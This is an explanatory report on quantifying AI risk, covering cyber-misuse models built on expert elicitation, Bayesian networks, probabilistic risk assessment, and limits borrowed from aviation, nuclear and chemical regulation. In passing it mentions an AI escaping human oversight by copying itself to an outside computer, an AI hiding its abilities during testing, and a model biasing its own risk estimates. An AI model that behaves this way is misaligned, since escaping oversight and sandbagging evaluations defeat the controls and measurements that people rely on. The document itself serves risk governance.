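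Where any one of several routes is enough, the analyst multiplies the routes' chances of failure and subtracts the result from one. Suppose criminals can get in by deceiving an employee, which works 12% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 9% of the time. If the two are independent and the criminals can try both, both fail about 80% of the time (0.88 × 0.91), so the criminals get in about 20% of the time. Adding 12% and 9% would double-count the cases where both routes work. If the criminals can try only one route, their chance of getting in is that route's success rate.

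Under these rules, help from AI can matter most at the steps least likely to succeed without it. Making a step certain to succeed raises the overall chance of success fivefold if that step previously succeeded 20% of the time, but by only 18% if it succeeded 85% of the time. Small improvements to many steps also add up. Raising the chance of success at each of four steps from 50% to 60% roughly doubles the chance that all four succeed, from 6% to 13%.

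### A six-step method

The method that Murray and colleagues propose builds such a model for each of several scenarios and links it to tests of AI ability.

1. Analysts choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. The categories in their cyber example allow 560 combinations. They drop the unrealistic and uncommon ones and keep those where they expect AI to make a difference.
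2. They break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. They estimate each factor without AI, using historical rates, case studies and an expert reviewer. This gives the baseline for marginal risk.
4. They choose an indicator of AI ability for each factor. In practice this is a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, because benchmarks are cheap to repeat on new models.
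5. Experts estimate how each factor would change at different levels of AI ability.
6. A computer combines the estimates into a range for the total harm.

The fifth step is the most laborious. Experts assume that one benchmark task is the hardest an AI model can solve more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to complete a certain step of the attack. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. When a developer later tests a real model, the model's benchmark results show which estimates apply, so the experts don't need to make new ones for every release.

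Murray and colleagues collect the estimates using the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. The experts then discuss their reasons as a group and privately revise their numbers, and the analysts combine the revised estimates. Asking for the extremes as well as a best guess helps reduce overconfidence.

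The extremes also affect the result directly. Suppose an expert's best guess is 1,200 attempts a year, with a minimum of 800 and a maximum of 4,000. For quantities like this, the method uses a distribution whose mean is (minimum + 4 × best guess + maximum) / 6. If the expert's extremes are treated as hard limits, the mean is 1,600 attempts. With a 3% success rate and $1 million in harm per success, expected harm is $48 million a year, compared with $36 million using the best guess alone.

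The final step is a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks a random value for every factor from one expert's ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times across all the experts. The results show how likely the expected harm is to exceed a given amount, so a company can compare them with a limit.

To check the third step, the researchers changed three of the 12 probabilities in a baseline model before sending it to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and one model, and he might have missed errors too small to look strange.

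### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It uses two benchmarks as indicators, each with 40 tasks. Cybench consists of security competition puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws.

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Those nine made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Even this required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, covering ten factors at five levels of ability. For the other scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different security experts, and one human expert reviewed its answers for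 anything implausible.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in October 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline, with the largest increase in the amateur phishing scenario. Expected harm was even higher with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. Models have improved a lot since October 2025, so the higher estimates are probably more relevant now.

The number of attackers, the probability of success and the damage per attack each contributed a lot to the increase in some scenarios and little in others. This is evidence against giving each factor one fixed weight, even within cybercrime. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause, which the simulated experts explained partly by the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure.

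The two exceptions were ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by states, where expected harm fell with the AI of October 2025. The stated reason was that the tools would hinder skilled attackers, and the simulated experts' small reductions to several factors multiplied into a large overall effect. Murray and colleagues found another cause in the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. In the earlier example, narrowing the range from 800–4,000 attempts to 1,000–1,400 would cut the mean from 1,600 to 1,200 without changing the best guess. At least part of the fall therefore seems to come from how the model expressed uncertainty.

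Only the ransomware scenario allows a comparison between human and simulated experts. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply in the formula, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also sometimes expected less harm from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though the prompt said that it could solve all the easier ones too.

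Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they consider the results useful for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. This seems right, although the comparisons between scenarios also depend mostly on simulated experts.

### Bayesian networks and shared causes

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps gives the wrong answer if the analyst ignores a cause that the steps share. Suppose 20% of attackers are skilled. A skilled attacker completes each of two steps 80% of the time, and an unskilled one 10% of the time. Across all attackers, each step succeeds 24% of the time, so treating the steps as independent gives about a 6% chance of completing both. But skilled attackers complete both steps 64% of the time and unskilled ones 1% of the time, so the true average is about 14%, more than twice that estimate.

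A Bayesian network handles this by adding the shared cause to the model. The network is a diagram in which each node is a variable, such as the attacker's skill or the success of a step, and each arrow shows that one variable affects another. A table at each node gives the probability of each outcome for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In the example, arrows run from skill to both steps.

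The network also updates its estimates when new evidence arrives. If investigators learn that an attacker has completed the first step, the chance that the attacker is skilled rises from 20% to 67%, and the chance of completing the second step rises from 24% to 57%.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes using such networks to decide when AI makes the risk of cyberattacks intolerable. Its case study is phishing, where AI can make fraudulent messages more convincing, personal and numerous, but can also help defenders catch them. A network can include both attackers' abilities and defences, so a better text generator raises the estimated risk and a new filter lowers it. The paper describes how to build the networks but does not set a threshold.

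The proposal also combines expert opinion with scarce data by treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observed cases. Suppose an expert believes that 30% of a certain kind of message will fool its recipient, and the analysts count this opinion as 20 cases, six of them successes. If a trial of 50 messages then produces five successes, the combined estimate is 11 out of 70, or 16%. An opinion counts as more cases when the expert is more confident, so an overconfident expert can outweigh a good deal of real data.

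Jackson and colleagues list several limits of Bayesian networks. Arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, so the network cannot directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. The probability tables also grow quickly as causes are added. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for eight combinations, and one with ten causes needs them for 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of these numbers, because the data do not exist.

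The nine cyber models are also Bayesian networks, but simple ones. They link the steps through the AI's benchmark score. They do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that easier attacks could attract more attackers. The same problem affects how the $36 million example divides the increase between attempts and success. If criminals made the 200 extra attempts only because success had become more likely, the higher success rate caused the whole increase.

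### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for spacecraft and nuclear power stations. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* applies the method to AI systems. It covers many more kinds of harm than the cyber models, but its estimates are less precise. The paper states a preference for "a mediocre answer to the right question".

Assessors work through a list of a system's capabilities, areas of knowledge, means of acting on the world, and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and consider what new harms would become possible. This is similar to assigning each item a weight, but it produces a list of specific scenarios. They also look at pairs of items, because cybersecurity knowledge and privileged network access, for example, may be far more dangerous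 together than separately.

They then trace each scenario as a chain of events, working forwards from the system to the harm and backwards from the harm to its possible causes. They consider harms that result from incompetence, such as a wrong diagnosis, and harms that result from competence, such as a well-executed plan that nobody wanted. They expect competence to cause the larger harms, which standard tests for errors would not find.

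The assessors rate each scenario's severity and likelihood. Severity has six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with descriptions for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. Each likelihood level is a range of odds over the assessment period. A matrix combines the two ratings into one of ten risk levels. According to Murray and colleagues, assessors can estimate likelihood by multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. If these are 50%, 10% and 1%, the likelihood is 1 in 2,000.

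*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls this kind of method semi-quantitative, because it attaches numbers to judgments that are otherwise qualitative. Wide ranges suit the evidence better than a figure such as 0.05%, but two scenarios with the same ratings can differ greatly in expected harm, as in the risk matrices that Cox examined. The method can therefore separate a minor risk from a catastrophic one, but a company whose estimate is near its limit would need a more detailed model.

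When assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning to try to narrow the gap, and they choose the highest reasonable estimate so as not to understate the risk. This is a sensible precaution for a safety limit, but it means analysts should not add up the results as though they were averages.

### Missing scenarios and thin data

An expected-harm estimate covers only the scenarios someone has modelled. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that were common in the past, and their nine scenarios do not add up to the total risk of cybercrime. An attack nobody has tried is especially hard to include because its baseline is zero, so there is nothing to multiply.

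After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues concluded that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can show that a system exceeds a risk threshold, but not that it stays within it. They suggest that comparing safety measures may need only a rough or low estimate, while setting or enforcing a threshold may need cautious assumptions and an upper bound.

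The workshop participants were also sceptical about adding detail. A detailed model can show which step is the bottleneck, and each small step is easier to match to a benchmark. But each step needs its own estimate, and where evidence is poor, a longer model may look more accurate without being so. Murray and colleagues recognise this trade-off and avoid splitting a step if there is good data on its overall result. That seems a better rule for most companies than modelling every step they can think of.

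Data on attacks is poor because criminals rarely describe their failures and victims often keep quiet. Estimates of harm also tend to miss rare disasters. If 99% of successful attacks cost $500,000 and 1% cost $50.5 million, the average is $1 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack would say $500,000, half the average. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably understates risk in such cases, and recommend modelling extreme events separately.

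Analysts cannot check a model of AI catastrophes against past records, as they can a flood model, because AI has not yet caused the catastrophes that the model is meant to help prevent. Even the baseline of attacks without AI is becoming harder to measure, since soon few attackers will be working without it. Researchers can still check part of the model by running a trial in which novices attempt one step with and without AI, then comparing the result with the model's estimate for that step. Murray and colleagues want to publish their predictions before such trials, which would stop them from adjusting the model afterwards.

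Estimating how factors depend on each other takes more data as the number of factors grows. A model with five factors has ten pairs that could be related, and one with ten factors has 45. Most current models assume the factors are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified, because an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. But estimating every relationship would add more uncertain numbers. A reasonable compromise is to include only the few shared causes that could change the decision. One of these is the quality of the tests. If an AI system hides its abilities, or testers do not try hard enough to find them, every estimate based on its benchmark scores will be too low.

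### Disagreement between experts

Experts disagree even with structured elicitation. In the ransomware study, their estimates of quantities varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, and the variation grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability.

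Murray and colleagues also examined whether the experts recognised when they were outliers. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average should arguably give a wider range. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the average and the width of its range was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with an average of 0.38. An expert's stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to how much weight the estimate deserves, although the group's average could be wrong too.

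Averaging experts' estimates can hide a disagreement that affects the decision. Suppose a company's limit on expected harm is $50 million, and it asks two experts about the attacks in the earlier example. Both expect a 3% success rate, but one expects 1,200 attempts and the other 5,000, so their estimates of harm are $36 million and $150 million. The average of $93 million is over the limit, but the decision depends on the number of attempts, so the company should focus on investigating that number.

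Specialists disagree about whether language models should stand in for human experts. The practical argument for using them is that few people understand both AI and the relevant field, and a single ransomware model took up to a month of their part-time work. Some workshop participants noted promising results in which simulated estimates closely tracked human ones. Others objected to the lack of evidence that the estimates are accurate. Jackson and colleagues add that the method is circular, because it relies on AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems, and that a more capable model might bias its answers. Policymakers may also distrust even good results.

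At present, the objections to using simulated experts to set a limit are stronger than the arguments for it. In the one scenario with a human comparison, the simulated experts gave much lower estimates of total harm, and underestimating harm is more dangerous than overestimating it. They are still useful for testing how a model behaves and for finding the estimates that most need a human expert.

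The workshop came closer to agreement on using several risk models instead of one, much as weather forecasters combine forecasts. Expected harm might be $30 million under one model and $300 million under another, while the same safeguard would prevent the most harm under both. A company could then choose that safeguard with some confidence, but it could not tell whether the system met a limit of $100 million.

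Participants agreed less on how often to update a model. They generally favoured updating it when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack, and not only on fixed dates. They suggested recording the assumptions behind each number so that analysts can see which ones no longer hold after such a change.

### Harms that are difficult to estimate

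Loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight, has no historical rate on which to base an estimate. Murray and colleagues believe their method could apply to loss of control because it also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm, but they have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. Cybersecurity specialists also have a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, and there is no equivalent for the ways an AI system might escape oversight.

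If experts put the yearly chance of such an escape anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1 million, their average would carry very little information. The causal model could still be useful without the numbers. If every route to escape the experts can think of requires the system to copy itself to an outside computer, preventing that step would block all of them, whatever their probabilities, but it would not block a route they had missed.

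Rights violations pose a different difficulty, because their number may be easy to estimate but their severity is not. A company could predict that a biased hiring system will wrongly reject 400 disabled applicants a year. To include them in the same total as cyberattacks, it would need to put a price on each rejection, and the total would then treat discrimination as something savings elsewhere could offset. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for bias or for effects on the labour market. A company can still use a causal model to find out how many people a system would wrong and which step causes the harm, but it should count these violations separately and set a separate limit for them.

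## Choosing a level by comparison with risks already accepted

The water company's engineers expect System A to make an average of 0.2 people ill per year, and they need a limit to compare this with. They could base the limit on a level of risk that people already seem to accept. They could infer that level from the risks people take in daily life, or copy a limit that regulators use for another technology, such as aircraft or nuclear power.

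### Inferring a level from behaviour

The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that society had reached acceptable balances between benefits and accidental deaths by trial, error and correction. If he was right, accident records should show where those balances lie. Using the records this way is called revealed preference, because it infers what people want from what they do.

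*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) summarises Starr's findings. People seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The acceptable risk seemed to grow with roughly the third power of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be about eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable. People also seemed to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease.

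Suppose the water company uses the first finding. Its plant supplies 20,000 people, and an accident would make 200 of them ill, so with System A each resident has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of falling ill. People who choose to swim in the local river have a 1 in 100 chance per year of catching a similar illness there. Residents have little choice about their tap water, so the company divides the swimmers' risk by 1,000 and gets a limit of 1 in 100,000. System A just meets this limit, but it would fail if the true ratio were 2,000.

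The ratio is not reliable enough for this. Otway and Cohen reanalysed Starr's data and found that risk rose with the 1.8 power of the benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would justify 3.5 times the risk if the activity is voluntary and 64 times if it is involuntary. The two curves also crossed, so no single ratio separated them. The involuntary curve was based on four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because natural hazards have no benefit. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gives about $100.

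Starr had also used miners' wages, which seemed to rise with danger according to the same third-power rule. But miners would earn something even in a perfectly safe mine. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the work itself, the relationship between danger and the remaining pay was nearly linear.

Better data would not remove the deeper objections to this method. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) point out in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that people choose between alternatives. A woman may drive to work on a dangerous road because there is no train and she would otherwise lose her job. She may still be angry about the state of the road, and if a train line opened, she might no longer accept the same risk. Fischhoff and colleagues conclude that no single number can express acceptable risk for a whole society.

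People also take risks without knowing how large they are. Otway and Cohen note that accident records show how many people died, not how many deaths people expected. Someone who smoked in 1940 did not show that they would accept the rate of lung cancer that doctors later measured. In an early survey, people generally considered existing risks too high, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had accepted them.

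Finally, even when two risks carry the same probability of death, people may object more to one because someone else imposes it on them, because they dread it, or because it falls on people who gain nothing from it. Some regulators allow for such differences. According to Koessler and colleagues, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

Revealed preference can still warn us that a proposed limit may be too loose. If the limit is 100 times looser than anything people currently tolerate from a similar activity, whoever proposes it should have to explain why. But revealed preference cannot show that a limit is right, because past behaviour also reflects poverty, ignorance and a lack of alternatives.

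### Copying a limit from another industry

One advantage of a regulator's limit over a level inferred from behaviour is that somebody chose it deliberately. The main figures from aviation and nuclear power are in different units, so a company cannot compare them directly.

| Limit | Level | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Aviation Administration, 1988 | 1 in a billion | Chance per flight-hour of a failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing |
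| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation, 2020: unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Risk of death to a member of the public per plant-year |
| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation, 2020: broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Risk of death to a member of the public per plant-year |
| NRC safety goal, 1986: prompt death | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents | Yearly risk from reactor accidents to an average person near the plant |
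| NRC safety goal, 1986: cancer | 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes | Yearly risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation to people nearby |

The aviation figure comes from accident records. Large aircraft had suffered about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident from system faults per 10 million flight-hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives each a limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour. An AI company that adopted 1 in a billion for its whole system would therefore set a limit 100 times stricter than the one for all of an aircraft's systems together.

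The same limit could also be far too loose. Suppose people use an AI assistant for a total of 500 million hours a day. A limit of 1 in a billion per hour of use would then allow a catastrophic failure every two days on average.

The British nuclear limits divide risks into three bands. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and one below the lower limit needs no special justification. The operator must reduce any risk between the two until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Koessler and colleagues trace the approach to a 1974 British law on workplace health and safety, and report that the US nuclear industry and international shipping also use it. Critics find it vague and say it can stifle innovation.

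With a single limit of 1 in 10,000, an operator at 1 in 11,000 would have no reason to install a cheap valve that halved the risk. With two limits, that operator falls in the middle band and must install the valve.

Starr proposed a similar pair of limits for nuclear power. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* quotes his upper limit as a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year, about the same as the risks of everyday life. It gives two conflicting figures for his lower target, 1 in 100 million and 0.1 deaths per million people (1 in 10 million). Anyone who copies a limit should check it against the original document, since an error like this changes the limit tenfold.

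The NRC also based its goals on everyday risks. When it adopted them, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The goals therefore limit the annual risk to about 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for death from cancer. An odd result of tying a limit to other risks is that if more people died on the roads, nuclear power stations could become more dangerous and still meet the goal for prompt death.

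None of these limits fits the water company well. Suppose one in 100 of the people who fell ill after an overdose would die. An accident would then kill two of the 20,000 residents. With a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident, each resident's risk of death would be 1 in 10 million per year. That is well inside the British "broadly acceptable" band, but it does not count the other 198 people who would fall ill. The company would have to find a limit for illness or set one itself.

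*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes another method, in which the US Food and Drug Administration considers how likely a medical device is to malfunction, how likely the malfunction is to harm the patient and how many patients are exposed. The paper concludes that no single approach suits every case.

### The rule that a new system must be at least as safe

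A regulator can also avoid choosing a number by requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the one it replaces. The French version of this rule is *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "overall at least as good". Ziosi and colleagues describe its use in European transport regulation, where a new system must not introduce more risk than the existing state of the art.

System A passes at the water plant because its yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, lower than the 1 in 800 for staff working by hand. The rule compares overall risk, so a new system can also pass if it causes more accidents of one kind but enough fewer of another to offset them.

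GAMAB and the marginal risk limits that AI companies use both compare risk with a baseline. But a marginal limit usually allows some increase with each release, while GAMAB allows none when one system replaces another. Total risk can still grow under GAMAB if companies install more systems. For example, an agent slightly safer than a human operator might be so cheap that ten times as many plants start dosing chemicals automatically.

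*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* rejects average human performance as a safety standard for AI in defence, arguing that AI systems fail in distinctly and unpredictably different ways from humans. This objection is strong if the comparison covers only familiar errors. A tired operator may misread a gauge, but an agent could respond to a faulty sensor by raising the dose at every plant it controls. The comparison with human staff is reasonable as long as the engineers have included accidents of this kind in the 1 in 1,000.

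GAMAB also needs an existing system that does the same job as the new one. Such systems exist for driving trains and dosing water, but none does what developers expect of an AI far more capable than people, so the rule would have nothing to compare that AI with.

### Why an individual limit cannot control disasters

Suppose governments apply the British "broadly acceptable" level to an AI system used worldwide, allowing it to expose each of 8 billion people to a 1 in a million chance of death per year. Two very different systems would meet this limit.

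| | System that kills people separately | System that could kill everyone at once |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's yearly risk of death | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Average deaths per year | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| What happens in most years | About 8,000 people die | Nobody dies |
| Yearly chance of human extinction | Practically zero | 1 in a million |

Regulators also set a limit on societal risk because neither the individual limit nor a limit on expected deaths distinguishes between these systems.

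They often state it as a line on a frequency-fatality (F/N) diagram. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Analysts list every accident they can foresee, add up the frequencies of those that kill at least ten people, then at least 100, and so on, and draw a curve through the results. The installation passes if its whole curve stays below the limit line.

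The slope of the line depends on how much stricter one thinks the limit should be for larger accidents. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive advised that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. Analysts often extend this point into a line by making the limit ten times stricter for each tenfold increase in deaths. The Dutch guideline for industrial sites is 1 in 100,000 per year for ten or more deaths, and it becomes 100 times stricter for each tenfold increase.

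An invented chemical plant has three possible accidents, which would kill 10, 100 and 1,000 people. All probabilities are given as chances in a billion per year.

| Deaths (N) | Chance of this accident | Chance of N or more deaths | British line | Dutch guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,000 | 8,080 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 60 | 80 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 10,000 | 1 |

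The plant is far below the British line at every point. It also meets the Dutch guideline for 10 and 100 deaths, but its chance of killing 1,000 people is 20 times the guideline's limit. For an accident of that size, the British line allows 1 in 100,000 per year and the Dutch guideline 1 in a billion, a difference of a factor of 10,000. Local authorities can depart from the Dutch guideline if they give reasons, which narrows the gap in practice. Still, these are two rich democracies with large chemical industries, and their limits differ enough that an AI company can't look up a single number for "the level society accepts".

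Specialists disagree about whether 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk*, discusses the criticism that officials overreact to unlikely but conspicuous disasters and do too little about cars, diet and smoking, although most premature deaths do not happen in collective disasters. If the aim is to save as many lives as possible, a steep line can waste money that would have saved more people on the roads. But a disaster can also destroy the hospitals, families and institutions that would have helped the survivors. This argument for a steep line gets stronger as the disaster gets larger, and extinction would leave no survivors to help.

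### Proposed limits for extinction

Before AI, scientists working on the first atomic bomb had to consider an acceptable chance of extinction, because some worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the physicists, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance of this had been greater than three in a million, but that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no such calculation. The scientists' analysis gave physical reasons why the reaction could not spread and did not estimate a probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head".

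The story has still become a model for assessing AI risk. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that the physicist and AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark wants companies to repeat Compton's exercise before they release all-powerful systems. He calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, calls the probability that such an AI escapes human control the "Compton constant". The paper gives Compton's bound as three in 100,000, ten times the figure in Kent, and describes the story as apocryphal.

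The Compton constant only estimates risk, so a company that calculated it would still need to decide what value is too high. It also applies to a single event, so the paper adds a "control half-life", the time it takes for the chance of still having control to fall to 50%. If each new AI model brings a 1% chance of losing control and developers release one a year, the half-life is about 69 years, or about 17 years if they release four a year.

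The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a limit. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he starts from an acceptable chance of nuclear meltdown of 1 in 10 million per year. Extinction is worse, so he puts its acceptable chance at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports slightly different figures: 1 in a million per year for a meltdown and 1 in 100 million for extinction, which is about the risk from an asteroid. According to Koch, Russell thinks developers should have to show that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold before they deploy a product. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he asks governments to set an acceptable level for each type of consequence.

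Russell's figures are lenient by the standards of the industries he compares AI with, even though they sound strict. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 100 million annual chance of extinction corresponds to an average of 80 deaths per year. His limit for extinction is only 10 to 100 times lower than his limit for a meltdown, although extinction would kill millions of times as many people as even a very bad meltdown.

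Kent made this kind of comparison for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Physicists had calculated that the chance of it destroying the Earth over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, which they called a safe and stringent bound. Kent multiplied this bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got an upper limit of 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have authorised the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. His reasoning holds if a disaster that kills many people is at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths, though the leader of a panel at the European laboratory CERN called the multiplication "absurd".

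He then worked out what limit on extinction risk would be consistent with British policy on radioactive waste. That policy did not accept a risk above 1 in a million per year of killing about five people, which is an average of 5 deaths per million years. An extinction that killed 6 billion people would stay within that average only if its probability were below about 1 in 10^15 per year. Counting the future generations who would never live lowers the limit to 1 in 10^22.

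Extending other limits to 8 billion deaths gives different answers. No regulator designed these limits for events that large, and the table shows only what each would imply.

| Source of the comparison | Implied yearly limit on extinction |
|---|---|
| British "broadly acceptable" individual risk | 1 in a million |
| Russell's figures | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |
| British F/N line | 1 in 800 billion |
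| Kent, from radioactive waste | 1 in 10^15 |
| Kent, including future generations | 1 in 10^22 |
| Dutch F/N guideline | 1 in 6 × 10^22 |

The strictest of these is more than 10^16 times lower than the loosest, so someone who wants a particular answer could probably find a respectable precedent for it.

For now, the choice of precedent may matter less than this suggests, because prominent people's estimates of AI risk are far above every limit in the table. The article that quotes Russell gives the odds of catastrophic harm to humanity as 25% according to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% according to Elon Musk and 10% according to Sundar Pichai of Google. These are personal guesses, they include catastrophes short of extinction, and they do not specify a period. Spread evenly over a century, a 25% chance is about 0.3% a year, almost 3,000 times the loosest limit in the table. Even a developer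 who put the risk at a hundredth of that figure could not defend it by choosing a more favourable precedent from the table. It would have to argue that these precedents do not apply, or that the benefits justify a greater risk.

Few AI companies have stated a risk limit that could be compared with risks already accepted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one provider 7% on setting a risk tolerance because its framework only implied one through capability thresholds.

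### Whether the comparison works for AI

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-10 chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Axios argues that hardly anyone would accept such odds for aircraft, medicines or nuclear power. The analogy is effective, but aviation differs from advanced AI in at least three relevant ways.

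Aviation regulators could set their limit because they had accident records. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that AI is taking over tasks in which people used to rely on instinct, such as emergency response and urgent medical triage. Society has never agreed on an acceptable failure rate for these tasks and has no accident record to derive one from. The paper calls for structured public deliberation to set these rates. Databases of AI incidents do not fill the gap, because they depend on voluntary reports and, as Ziosi and colleagues note, may contain the events that got the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones.

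The lack of a record is a smaller problem when AI takes over an established task. The aviation limit can apply to an AI that controls an aircraft, and the water company can look up how often plants like its own have had accidents. The problem is much more serious for extinction. Starr argued that society finds an acceptable level of risk by trial, error and correction, but nobody could correct an error that killed everyone.

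Failures of AI systems may also be correlated. Suppose 10,000 hospitals use AI to sort emergency patients, and each hospital's AI has a 1 in a million chance per year of failing catastrophically. If the hospitals use unrelated systems, the chance of two or more failing in the same year is about 1 in 20,000, and the chance of all of them failing is practically zero. If they all use one model with a single hidden flaw, there is a 1 in a million chance per year that all 10,000 fail together. Both cases average 0.01 failures per year, and the risk to any one patient is the same.

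Aircraft of the same type share flaws too, but they usually crash one at a time, which gives regulators a chance to ground the rest. That makes a limit per flight-hour adequate. For widely copied AI models, regulators should apply an F/N line to all the copies together. Otherwise each hospital could meet its own limit while the country faced a risk of disaster that no hospital had assessed.

The remaining difference is in the benefits. Koch reports Russell's explanation that people accept a small risk of meltdown because the benefit of nuclear power is clear and engineers can quantify the safeguards. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Any sensible passenger would refuse. But a passenger might accept the same 1%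 if the taxi were rushing a dying child to hospital, so the refusal does not show that 1% is always too much.

AI could turn out to resemble either journey. If it cures major diseases, a limit copied from a technology with modest benefits may be too strict. But unlike the passenger, who can refuse the jump, most of the 8 billion people who would bear the risk of extinction from AI have no part in the decision, and some of them would get little of the benefit. Under Starr's distinction, their risk is involuntary, and he found that people accept far less involuntary risk than voluntary risk.

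## Choosing a level by weighing benefits, and limits that benefits cannot move

A limit copied from aviation or nuclear power doesn't reflect how much good an AI system might do. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to weigh AI's benefits directly, because no other industry offers comparable ones. Cost-benefit analysis does this by expressing the harm, the benefits and the cost of safety measures in one unit, usually money. The acceptable level is the risk at which going ahead stops being worthwhile. Few regulators appear to have set a limit this way.

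Some people reply that certain risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit. They propose red lines, which are limits that no expected benefit may override.

### Finding the break-even risk

An accident at the water plant would kill two residents and make another 198 ill. If the company values each death at $10 million and each illness at $50,000, an accident costs about $30 million. Suppose System A would save $60,000 a year in wages and chemicals. That saving would offset an extra 2 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year, since 0.002 × $30 million is $60,000. Staff working by hand already have a 1.25 in 1,000 chance, so an agent that saves this much is worth using if the yearly chance of an accident is no more than 3.25 in 1,000, or about 1 in 310.

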